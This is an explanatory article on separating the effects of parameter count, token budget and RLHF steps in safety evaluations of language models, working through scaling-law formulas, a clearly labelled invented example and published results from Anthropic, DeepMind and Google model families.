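# Separating the effects of model size, training tokens and RLHF steps in safety evaluations of language models

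## What are parameter count, token budget and RLHF steps, and how do they become confounded?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its predictions depend on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Small research models have a few million of them, and large models have hundreds of billions or more. Developers often build a family of models that differ in parameter count, and safety researchers often run one test on the whole family, such as measuring how often each model refuses a dangerous request or agrees with a user who is wrong. In such a size sweep, the measured rate rises or falls with parameter count, and it is easy to mistake that trend for the effect of size.

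The line shows the effect of size only if the models are otherwise identical, which they usually aren't. A model's behaviour also depends on how much text it processed in training and how much further training it had from human ratings of its answers. Both can change along with size because of how developers make these models.

### How a language model is made

The first and longest stage is pretraining. Developers collect a large body of text, the corpus, and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and after every batch of text an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and reserved 660 million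 of them for testing.

The score on held-out text of this kind is the pretraining loss, and a lower loss is better. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the pretraining loss is the average over all tokens, measured in nats. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², about 14%.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a 405-billion-parameter base model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then produces fragments of unrelated web pages.

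The recipe for turning a base model into an assistant comes largely from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which used OpenAI's GPT-3. The first step was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trained on about 13,000 good answers that contractors had written to prompts. The second was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Contractors ranked several model answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, called the preference model (or reward model), to predict the rankings. The language model then answered 31,000 prompts, the preference model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

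An RLHF step is one such change to the weights, driven by a preference score. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports an Anthropic study of seven model sizes. In that study, if one answer scores a point higher than another, the preference model predicts that people will prefer it about 73% of the time.

Researchers can measure how much RLHF a model has had by counting steps or by measuring how far its output probabilities have moved, usually with KL divergence. This is the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's new probability times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one. It is zero if nothing has changed. If a model refuses a certain request half the time before RLHF and 90% of the time afterwards, and we count only "refuses" and "complies" as responses, the divergence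 is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. The number of steps a model needs to reach a given divergence depends on the batch size, the learning rate and the model itself.

Training recipes vary. Bai and colleagues had no separate supervised stage and started RLHF from a model trained to imitate its own behaviour under a helpful prompt. Lambert now counts RLHF as one of three kinds of training after pretraining, and the newest rewards answers that a program can check. The number of RLHF steps therefore covers only part of a recent model's training after pretraining.

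Developers can save a copy of a model's weights, called a checkpoint, at any point during training. Checkpoints let researchers test the same model at several stages of training. For example, *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) tested a model of one fixed size at checkpoints ranging from 33.6 million to 400 billion training tokens.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

In this literature, N is the parameter count, which is what "model size" usually means. D is the token budget, the number of tokens the model processes in pretraining. C is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining.

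Each of these figures is a little less reliable than it looks. Kaplan and colleagues exclude from N the parameters that translate tokens into the model's internal format, because the trends come out cleaner that way, while other researchers count every parameter. Published values of D can differ even for the same model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists 168 billion training tokens for the 137-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA, while *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 674 billion.

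Training compute C can be estimated from parameter count N and token count D with the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Calculating how to change the weights takes about twice as many, another 4N, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives 3.14 × 10²³. The rule leaves out all compute used after pretraining. That share used to be small, and was still only about 5% of the total for DeepSeek's R1 model by Lambert's figures, but it is growing.

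D/N, the number of tokens per parameter, measures how long a model trained relative to its size. All eight GPT-3 models trained on 300 billion tokens, so D/N fell from 2,400 for the smallest, with 125 million parameters, to 1.7 for the largest. Compute, C, rose 1,400-fold over the same range, in proportion to size. A researcher who plots a behaviour against N for this family is therefore also plotting it against C and, in reverse, against D/N.

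### An invented example

Suppose someone trained eight models, one for each combination of two sizes, two token budgets and two lengths of RLHF, and measured how often each refused a set of dangerous requests. The numbers are made up.

| Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Refusals after 200 RLHF steps | Refusals after 1,000 RLHF steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 10% | 30% |
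| 1 billion | 200 billion | 20% | 40% |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 15% | 50% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 25% | 60% |

Few laboratories would train all eight models. They would more likely train a small model on little text with a short RLHF run, and a large model on ten times the text with a long run. These two models are at opposite corners of the table, with refusal rates of 10% and 60%. A paper reporting only these two would show refusals rising by 50 percentage points as size grows tenfold.

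In the full table, size alone adds 5 points after short RLHF and 20 after long RLHF. Extra text adds 10 points throughout. Longer RLHF adds 20 points to a small model and 35 to a large one. A reader who saw only the diagonal comparison would attribute all of these gains to size.

This is confounding. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as losing the ability to estimate some effects separately. Experimenters sometimes confound effects on purpose. The standards body ASTM calls this a useful technique when the confounded effects are of little interest, but in a size sweep they are often the effects that matter.

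Many studies hold the token budget constant, which removes one of the three effects from the comparison, but the number of RLHF steps can still differ between models. Suppose both models train on 200 billion tokens and the small one's RLHF run stops early. The comparison is then between 20% and 60%, which still overstates the effect of size. Bai and colleagues stopped some of their RLHF runs early when training became unstable, and found that smaller models were generally harder to stabilise.

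Confounding of this kind appears in the data as collinearity, an exact straight-line relation between two explanatory variables. From the diagonal cells alone, a regression could assign all 50 points to size, all 50 to RLHF, or split them in any proportion, and fit perfectly each time. Adding more models does not help if they all lie on the same diagonal. Imperfect correlation causes a milder form of the same problem. *Performance of binary prediction models in high-correlation low-dimensional settings*, a paper on clinical statistics, notes that such data allow several sets of coefficients that predict the outcome almost equally well.

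Interaction means that the effect of one variable depends on the value of another, as the effect of size depends on RLHF in the table. Unlike confounding, it can't be removed by experimental design. MathWorld's *Interaction Effect* gives a simple way to measure it from four cells: add the two in which both variables are low or both are high, and subtract the other two. For the models with 20 billion tokens, that is 50 + 10 − 15 − 30, or 15 points. The size of the interaction depends somewhat on the scale. The larger model size multiplies the odds of refusal by about 1.6 after short RLHF and 2.3 after long RLHF, so the interaction is still there but looks weaker than in percentages, where the increases are 5 and 20 points.

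Real models show interactions too. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered their small models' average score on standard question-answering tests without worked examples but raised that of their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models, so there is no single "effect of RLHF" for that family. Size and token budget can interact just as strongly. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) used language models to predict how long people take to read Chinese text. On one set of reading times, which size did better depended on when training stopped. Larger models reached the best fit early in training, but from about 1.2 billion tokens onwards the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 14-million-parameter one at every checkpoint.

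### What a comparison of sizes can ask

"What does size do?" is really several questions, and the invented table gives them different answers.

An equal-token comparison increases N while holding D fixed, which measures the effect of extra parameters on models that processed the same amount of text. In the table, that effect is 5 points or 20, depending on RLHF. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses this approach to study neurons that recur in separately trained models. It compares checkpoints from the same training step, at which every size had processed the same number of tokens, and finds a steady relation with size after roughly 50 billion tokens. More training at a fixed size produced no comparable relation, so token exposure alone could not explain the trend. However, compute and tokens per parameter still vary with model size in such a comparison.

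Somebody with a fixed budget would rather compare models at equal C, which means that a larger model trains on less text. In the table, training 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes the same compute as training 10 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. After short RLHF the larger model refuses less often than the smaller one (15% against 20%), but after long RLHF it refuses more often (50% against 40%). So the direction of the size effect can differ from the one in the equal-token comparison. For general ability, the best-known example is the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher and about four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

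A third option is to compare models with the same pretraining loss, meaning that they predict text equally well. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss after fewer tokens, so in an equal-loss comparison the larger model has usually processed less text. The invented table doesn't include losses, so the researcher can't use it to calculate the size effect at equal loss. That would require a checkpoint of the larger model from when its loss matched the smaller model's. If that checkpoint fell between 20 and 200 billion tokens, and refusals rose steadily over that range, the size effect after short RLHF would be between −5 and +5 points.

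Finally, we can compare models along the path a developer would follow, where a bigger model also gets more data and perhaps more RLHF. The changes in D are then part of the effect we want to measure. If D grows in proportion to N and RLHF stays short, refusals go from 10% to 25%. If the RLHF run grows as well, they go from 10% to 60%. That 50-point difference was misleading as an effect of size, but it is a good estimate of how the next generation of models will differ, provided that developers keep to the same path. They have not always done so. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, Kaplan's group had advised that with ten times the compute, developers should train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues instead advised scaling both equally, by a little over three times each.

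Whether a study fixes the token budget or scales it with model size can change what it concludes. *The Price of Token Boundaries* (2026) tests an alternative way of splitting text into tokens, and compares model sizes both at a fixed token budget and at 20 tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the alternative's penalty in predicting text shrinks from 18% at 24 million parameters to under 3% at 387 million. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) studies a different modification and trains every size on 164 million tokens. Its penalty grows with size, from 1.18 to 2.15 nats. But a billion-parameter model would normally need about 20 billion tokens, and the paper leaves open whether the penalty would disappear with enough data.

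None of the four questions is the only correct one, so a study has to state which it is asking. It also has to state whether it tested the models before RLHF, after the same number of RLHF steps, or after whatever RLHF run each size happened to get. It should define "larger" too. McKenzie and colleagues call a model larger if it used more training compute, whether from more parameters or more data. They warn that comparing compute across model families can mislead because the families balance parameters and data differently.

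### Why this matters for a threshold

Safety researchers sometimes go beyond reporting a trend and claim that a behaviour appears at a certain parameter count. If a model in the invented example counts as "refusing reliably" at 50%, the diagonal cells suggest that reliable refusal appears between 1 and 10 billion parameters. But no model of any size in the table reaches 50% with only 200 RLHF steps. With a 40% threshold, a 1-billion-parameter model qualifies if it has enough training text and enough RLHF.

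The mistake is more serious when the behaviour is dangerous and a developer or regulator uses the threshold to decide which models need testing. A small model trained for unusually long could then show the behaviour but go untested. Parameter count can be a very poor guide to behaviour when models are trained differently. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter model, after RLHF, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without it.

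## What does a size trend mean when every model was trained on the same tokens?

Anthropic trained every size of the research models it built in 2021 and 2022 on 400 billion tokens, so the token budget did not change with size as it could in the invented example. Its researchers plotted many safety-related behaviours against the size of these models, which makes the models a good case for examining what a size trend can show when the number of training tokens is fixed.

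### The models and their text

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes seven models, each roughly four times the size of the one before. The last column below is tokens divided by parameters, and the other columns come from the paper.

| Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Training compute (C), operations | Tokens per parameter (D/N) |
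|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 400 billion | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 30,800 |
| 42 million | 400 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 9,500 |
| 197 million | 400 billion | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 2,030 |
| 810 million | 400 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 494 |
| 2.7 billion | 400 billion | 6.5 × 10²¹ | 148 |
| 13 billion | 400 billion | 3.0 × 10²² | 31 |
| 52 billion | 400 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 7.7 |

Parameter count and compute both rise about 4,000-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while tokens per parameter falls 4,000-fold. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. So most of these models were trained on far more text than a developer trying to save compute would have used, and the largest on less.

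The parameter counts exclude the embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers, as in the study by Kaplan's group. This makes little difference for the large models. But the vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, and the smallest model represents each one with 512 numbers, which adds at least 34 million parameters to the 13 million in the table. With embeddings included, the largest model is at most about 1,100 times the size of the smallest, not 4,000, and any trend among the small models looks steeper.

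About 10% of the training text was Python code. Most of the rest was heavily filtered web pages (220 billion tokens) and books from the internet (128 billion). That leaves about 12 billion tokens for Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, scientific papers, legal documents, film scripts and everything else. Askell and colleagues removed near-duplicates and trained on the text once, so each model's token budget is also the amount of distinct text it was trained on.

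They also held the models' proportions constant, with a width of 128 times the number of layers, and otherwise trained much as OpenAI had trained GPT-3. Other settings may still have varied with size. Developers usually adjust the learning rate to the size of the model, for instance. Hoffmann and colleagues used a maximum of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for their smallest models and 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ for their largest. In practice, making a model larger involves adjustments like these, so a size trend includes their effects.

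The 400 billion figure also doesn't apply to the paper's coding tests. For those, Askell and colleagues trained the models on another 100 billion tokens of Python, a little over two passes through 45 billion distinct tokens.

### A wrong token count

A mistake in one paper shows how little a size trend depends on knowing the token budget. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared Google's PaLM models with several other families, including Anthropic's, on tasks from a contest McKenzie and colleagues ran to find cases where larger models do worse. An earlier version of the paper listed the Anthropic models as trained on 850 billion tokens. A later version corrected this to 400 billion, the figure McKenzie and colleagues also give.

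Wei and colleagues do not explain the slip, but a plausible source is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). That paper used a second set of Anthropic models with the same architecture and training setup, except that they were trained on 850 billion tokens.

Compute is proportional to the token count D, so the error multiplied every Anthropic compute figure by 850/400, or 2.125. The corrected figure for the 52-billion-parameter model is 124 zettaFLOPs (a zettaFLOP is 10²¹ operations), and the wrong token count would make it about 264. GPT-3, at 315, would then appear to have used slightly more compute than that model, when it actually used two and a half times as much. Tokens per parameter would be 16 instead of 7.7, close enough to Chinchilla's 20 that the largest model would no longer appear to have been trained on too few tokens.

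Within the family, though, the error doesn't change how the models compare. On a logarithmic compute axis, it shifts the whole Anthropic curve a third of a power of ten to the right without changing its shape, so nothing in the plot would alert a reader. On a parameter axis, the error has no effect.

### Size and compute on a single line

The same property makes it impossible to separate size from compute. Take one of Askell and colleagues' results. They gave each model 1,000 sentence openings, half of them toxic, and had an automatic detector score the continuations. Average toxicity rose with model size. They then put 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful assistant in front of the text, and toxicity fell. For the toxic openings, it fell further in larger models, and the authors write that this larger reduction "emerges at 12B parameters". (They mean the model in the table's sixth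 row, which has 12.6 billion by their own formula.)

The effect could equally be said to emerge at 3 × 10²² training operations, or once a model has 31 or fewer training tokens per parameter. Because every model was trained on the same tokens, these figures and the model size all describe the same point on the curve.

The algebra is short. Since C ≈ 6ND,

log C = log N + log 6D.

With D fixed, the last term is a constant, so log C and log N always rise together by the same amount. Now suppose a researcher tries to separate them by regressing some behaviour y on both:

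y = a + b log N + c log C.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

y = (a + c log 6D) + (b + c) log N.

The data determine only the sum b + c, so any split of that sum between size and compute fits equally well. This is the same collinearity as in the invented example. The token budget never varies, so its effect becomes part of the constant term and the regression can't estimate it.

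Pretraining compute isn't a separate cause of the trend in the way a different corpus would be, because nobody can add compute to a model of this kind without adding parameters or tokens. But it's unclear whether to use size or compute to predict results for a model that isn't in the table.

Suppose Anthropic had trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 1.6 trillion tokens. If the behaviour depends only on N, the new model should behave like the original 13-billion-parameter model. If it depends only on C, the new model should behave like the 52-billion-parameter model, which used the same compute. If it depends only on D/N, which would be 123 tokens per parameter, the new model should behave like a model of about 3 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. The results from the seven original models are equally compatible with all three predictions.

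### What the trend does answer

The trend still directly measures how safety results change with model size when training tokens are equal. The researchers chose the sizes and trained every model on the same text, so they don't need to adjust statistically for tokens.

The PaLM results show the problem with comparing models trained on different numbers of tokens. Wei and colleagues found that on six of the contest's eleven tasks, PaLM's performance first fell with size and then recovered. They suggest that medium-sized models are capable enough to do an easier, distracting task instead of the intended one, and that large models can ignore the distraction. The three larger PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, had all trained on 780 billion tokens, but the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, had trained on only 40 billion. So between the two smallest models, parameters increase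 eightfold and training tokens nearly twentyfold.

On a test of simple logical inference, accuracy fell from 100% at 1 billion parameters to 0% at 8 billion, then rose to 58% and 76% in the two larger models. The three largest models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the rise can't be due to more training text. The 1-billion model was trained on fewer tokens, and the 8-billion model may have learned the distracting task from the extra text. The Anthropic models were all trained on the same number of tokens.

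This answer has been established only for models trained on 400 billion tokens. A family trained on 100 billion or 2 trillion might show a steeper trend, a flatter one, or the same trend shifted sideways. Hoffmann and colleagues made this criticism of the scaling study by Kaplan's group, which trained all its models on the same number of tokens and so couldn't model the effect of changing that number. A sideways shift is the most obvious worry for a reported threshold, and we can estimate how large it might be.

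### How much text makes up for 9 billion parameters?

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, report that the ability to avoid biased or discriminatory answers when asked appears at 22 billion parameters. The next smaller size in their study was 13 billion. This leaves open whether a 13-billion-parameter model would have gained the ability if trained on more text.

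To estimate this we need a formula for the loss of any combination of size and text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted one to the final losses of over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. The published coefficients are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

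If the 22-billion-parameter model was trained on 400 billion tokens, like the other models in its series, its size penalty is 406.4/(2.2 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or 0.124 nats. (Ganguli and colleagues leave the description of the training data to earlier papers.) The penalty for 13 billion parameters is 0.148 nats, so the smaller model's loss is 0.024 nats higher. This gap is small, with the larger model typically giving the right token a probability about 2.5% higher in relative terms.

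At 400 billion tokens, both models have a text penalty of 410.7/(4 × 10¹¹)^0.28, or 0.232 nats. To match the larger model's loss, the smaller model's text penalty must fall by 0.024, to about 0.207. Solving 410.7/D^0.28 = 0.207 for D, without intermediate rounding, gives about 594 billion tokens. By this estimate, adding 9 billion parameters lowers the loss as much as training the smaller model on about 50% more text.

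The coefficients have a history, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, set out to reproduce the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 models from a published figure by reading off the position and colour of each dot. The published coefficients fitted these points badly, for two reasons. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the text penalty by 13% at 100 billion tokens, and the original fitting program had stopped before finding the best values, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. After dropping five outliers, Besiroglu and colleagues obtained

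L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The same calculation with each set of coefficients gives:

| Coefficients | Size gap between 13 and 22 billion (nats) | Text penalty at 400 billion tokens (nats) | Tokens the 13-billion model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.024 | 0.232 | 594 billion |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.025 | 0.203 | 630 billion |
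| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.024 | 0.119 | 751 billion |

All three agree on the size gap but differ on how much a model can still gain from more text at 400 billion tokens. If that gain is smaller, the small model needs more text to close the gap.

The last figure deserves the most weight because the refit matches the recovered data better and implies a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used. Their own coefficients imply about 70. Still, 751 billion is imprecise, because Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses from the plot only to within about 0.01 nats, and the whole gap here is 0.024. Which model takes less compute to train also depends on the fit. The 22-billion run takes 5.3 × 10²² operations, while the 13-billion run takes 4.6 × 10²² at 594 billion tokens and 5.9 × 10²² at 751 billion.

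Anthropic trained a model close to the one in this example. The second family, which Kadavath and colleagues used, includes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 850 billion tokens. If its exact size was 12.6 billion parameters, it needed between 610 and 790 billion tokens to match the predicted loss of the 22-billion-parameter model, so 850 billion was more than enough.

The step from 13 to 22 billion parameters is only just outside the range of the fitted data. Longer extrapolations are much less reliable. For the toxicity result, we would have to estimate how much text the 2.7-billion-parameter model needs to match the 13-billion one. The published coefficients give 3.4 trillion tokens, and the refit gives about 190 trillion. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) shows that this is a general problem with such formulas. In a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the best possible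 one disagreed 75-fold about the compute needed to reach a given loss when extrapolated far beyond the data.

The formula also assumes that extra parameters lower the loss by the same amount however much text a model was trained on. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Skaling* on two grids totalling over 500 training runs. Increasing parameters and text together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the gains from increasing each alone, and the formula's errors reached several percent where size and text were most out of balance. The 13-billion and 22-billion models are not at those extremes, and on Hoffmann and colleagues' original measurements the simple formula did about as well as the new formula in *Skaling*.

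The interaction between model size and training tokens could matter more for the 52-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 7.7 tokens per parameter. When Askell and colleagues had contractors compare the models' answers, ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed at 52 billion. The researchers attribute this to the raters, who had little training and an incentive to hurry. But if adding parameters helps less when training tokens are scarce, the token budget could explain some of the flattening.

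These calculations concern loss, so they apply to a behavioural threshold only if models with equal pretraining loss behave alike whatever their sizes. If that holds for moral self-correction, a threshold of 22 billion parameters in models trained on 400 billion tokens would fall to about 12 billion (using the refit) or 9 billion (using the published coefficients) in models trained on 850 billion tokens. If moral self-correction depends on size itself, training on more text won't move the threshold. The calculations also ignore RLHF, which all of Ganguli and colleagues' models had gone through.

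A behaviour can depend on loss and still get worse as loss falls. One of the tasks in McKenzie and colleagues' contest is to copy out a sentence that contains a mistake. Small models usually copy it faithfully, while larger ones more often correct it. This failure could still depend on loss alone, in which case smaller models would develop it too if they were trained on more text. Showing that it depends on something else would require two models with equal loss that behave differently.

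### One corpus

Anthropic's seven models were all trained on the same corpus, as well as the same number of tokens. Suppose a behaviour rises with the logarithm of model size at a rate b₁ for models trained on this corpus and b₂ for models trained on another. The seven models give an estimate of b₁ but no information about b₂, and adding more models trained on the same text wouldn't change that. Even a smooth trend across these models can't show that it holds on other data.

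Size trends may differ between model families trained on different text. McKenzie and colleagues list imitation of undesirable patterns in the training text as one of four likely causes of inverse scaling, and some texts contain more of these patterns than others. The rise in toxicity with size might therefore be flatter in a family trained on cleaner web pages.

For loss, the evidence is fairly reassuring. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their study on C4, a collection of web text, and on code from GitHub, and again found that parameters and tokens should be scaled about equally. They concluded that their results don't depend on the dataset as long as models don't see the same text twice.

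The effects could still differ in size. Videau and colleagues fitted the Hoffmann formula separately to their two grids, which come from different projects. With their rounded coefficients, the 13-billion-parameter model needs roughly 530 billion tokens under one fit and 720 billion under the other, though the corpus may be only part of the reason for the gap.

Models can also be about equally capable and still get different questions right. Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with identical architecture. One was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single pass through it, mixed with a larger amount of poorer web text. On a set of trivia questions, the first model got 650 right that the second got wrong, and the second got 826 right that the first got wrong. A safety test with a few hundred questions on a narrow subject could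 easily pick up such a difference, and someone comparing two model families might mistake it for an effect of size.

McKenzie and colleagues found that most of their prize-winning tasks showed inverse scaling in the majority of model families, from several developers. They take this as a sign that the trends are robust to differences in training data. This is encouraging evidence, but they awarded the prizes partly for robustness across families, including some that entrants couldn't access. Tasks whose trends depended on the corpus were less likely to win, so we can't estimate from the winners how common such tasks are.

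A better test is to vary the corpus. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets, using various token budgets. They wanted to predict loss and performance on ordinary benchmarks, but the same design would work for refusals or bias. A first check could use just four models, a small and a large one trained on each of two corpora, which would be enough to reveal a big difference between b₁ and b₂.

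## Is the same number of RLHF steps the same amount of RLHF at every size?

The same number of RLHF steps is probably not the same amount of RLHF at every size. The effect of a step depends on the learning rate, how accurately the preference model scores answers, and how the model behaved before RLHF, all of which can change with size. Anthropic's models had 400 billion pretraining tokens in common, but that doesn't equalize their RLHF, which starts only after pretraining.

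The number of RLHF steps can also differ between model sizes. Bai and colleagues mention in an appendix that they trained their larger models with RLHF for longer, and they think this produced a trend with size in one of their bias tests.

### A size trend from longer training

The test measured how strongly models associate occupations with gender. Each model completed sentences such as "For work, the mother is a ...". For each of 76 occupations, the researchers took the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after a female word to its probability after the matching male word, and averaged this over 12 pairs of words. The score is the average absolute value over all the occupations. A model whose probabilities don't depend on gender scores zero. Among the RLHF models, the score appeared to rise with size.

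Bai and colleagues attribute this to the way a lot of RLHF concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, much as lowering the temperature does in an ordinary language model. Temperature is a setting that controls how varied the output is. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Ignoring the rescaling, this multiplies every log ratio by 1/T, so at T = 0.6 the bias score rises by about two-thirds, although the model still links the same occupations to the same genders. When the researchers ran models from before RLHF at a temperature of about 0.6, the scores looked very similar to those of the RLHF models.

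More RLHF narrows the output further, and the larger models were trained with more of it. Bai and colleagues therefore think that the trend probably comes from the unequal amounts of RLHF and not from size itself. They don't report a comparison at equal run lengths, which would have tested this directly. The larger models had longer runs because they tolerated more RLHF and benefited from it in other ways.

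### Where size enters the procedure

Model size already matters in the first stage of Bai and colleagues' procedure, which trained every model to imitate how the 52-billion-parameter model behaved under a helpful prompt. The researchers recorded that model's 50 most probable next tokens at each position and trained models of all sizes to match them. The smallest model therefore had to imitate one 4,000 times its size, whereas the largest was imitating itself and got very close.

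The preference data came from crowdworkers, who talked to a model, saw two possible answers at each turn, and picked the more helpful one (or the more harmful one, if their task was to provoke bad behaviour). The main dataset has about 140,000 comparisons, and almost all the answers came from 52-billion-parameter models. Very few resemble what a small model writes, so a preference model trained on this data scores small models' answers less reliably. Bai and colleagues expected this to make RLHF difficult for small models, and found it "quite interesting" that models more than fifty times smaller than the 52-billion-parameter models improved at all.

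Preference models also vary in size. In one set of experiments, Bai and colleagues trained all seven language models against the same 52-billion-parameter preference model. In another, they trained each language model against a preference model of its own size, and the small language models eventually did poorly when the 52-billion-parameter preference model scored them. A size trend from the second set combines the effect of a larger language model with that of a better preference model.

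During the reinforcement learning itself, the reward for each answer was

reward = preference score − 0.001 × KL divergence.

The second term penalizes moving away from the starting model. Divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty came to less than 0.1 points, and Bai and colleagues suspect they could have left it out. The reward therefore did not keep models of different sizes at a similar distance from their starting points. Bai and colleagues set the RLHF learning rate at 1% of the pretraining rate. If the pretraining rate was lower for larger models, as is common, each RLHF step also changed their weights less.

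Other settings varied between experiments. The algorithm used each batch of answers once in the main size comparison, twice in the robustness experiments and four times for the final assistant. The robustness experiments also limited answers to 32 tokens, compared with 128 elsewhere. Bai and colleagues often measure training by the number of sampled answers, but 100,000 samples in one experiment can mean several times as many weight updates as in another.

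Finally, some runs became unstable and ended early. Bai and colleagues attribute this instability to the mismatch between small models' answers and the preference data. They also left a 3-billion-parameter coding model out of one comparison because they couldn't get its RLHF to run stably. Anyone who compares the last checkpoint at each size is therefore likely to compare short runs of small models with long runs of large ones.

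All this complicates the finding that RLHF made small models worse at standard tests and large models better. The large models improved only when the prompt contained no worked examples. With examples, the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did about as well as before RLHF. A programming test showed a similar split between small and large models. Bai and colleagues warn that researchers who study alignment only in small models could draw the wrong conclusions about large ones.

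The split could be a real effect of size, if large models have room to learn new behaviour without losing old skills. But Bai and colleagues add in a footnote that the source of the preference data may have mattered, since the data suited the 52-billion-parameter model best. They saw a possible sign of this in preferences about summaries written by a 6-billion-parameter model, where the accuracy of preference models changed abruptly somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters. They wondered whether the size of the model that wrote the summaries was the reason. Repeating the RLHF runs with preference data collected from a small model could test whether the data source explains the split.

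### Reward and the square root of KL divergence

If the number of steps is an unreliable measure of the amount of RLHF, the KL divergence between the current model and the starting one might be a better measure. Bai and colleagues found that for much of training, the preference score rose roughly linearly with the square root of this divergence.

Their explanation starts from the fact that KL divergence can never be negative. Its starting value of zero is therefore its minimum, and near a minimum a smooth function grows with the square of the distance. If training shifts the probability of each response i from pᵢ to pᵢ + δᵢ, then for small shifts

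KL ≈ ½ Σ δᵢ²/pᵢ.

The average reward changes by Σ δᵢrᵢ, where δᵢ is the change in the probability of response i and rᵢ is its score. This sum is usually not zero, because nobody had optimised the starting model for this reward. Doubling every δᵢ doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the KL divergence, so the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence.

We can check this with the earlier example of a model that refuses a request half the time. Suppose a refusal scores one point more than compliance.

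| Refusal rate after RLHF | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Square root of KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.14 |
| 70% | 0.2 | 0.082 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.368 | 0.61 |

The last column rises almost in proportion to the reward, even for the largest change.

Real RLHF moves models much further than this. At a divergence of 10 nats, a typical response from the trained model was about 22,000 times less probable before training. Still, Bai and colleagues take the straight line as evidence that most of RLHF stays within the range where the approximation holds. They also make the bolder guess that the line might be an upper limit on how much reward a given divergence can yield.

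Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved a limit of this kind for a simplified model, without assuming that changes are small. They suppose that the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the starting model chooses among responses without regard to quality. If training moves the model by K nats, then for any positive number t the average gain in quality is at most

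K/t + tσ²/2.

As t grows, the first term shrinks and the second increases. Their sum is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a maximum gain of σ√(2K). A divergence of 2 nats can raise quality by at most two standard deviations, and 8 nats by at most four.

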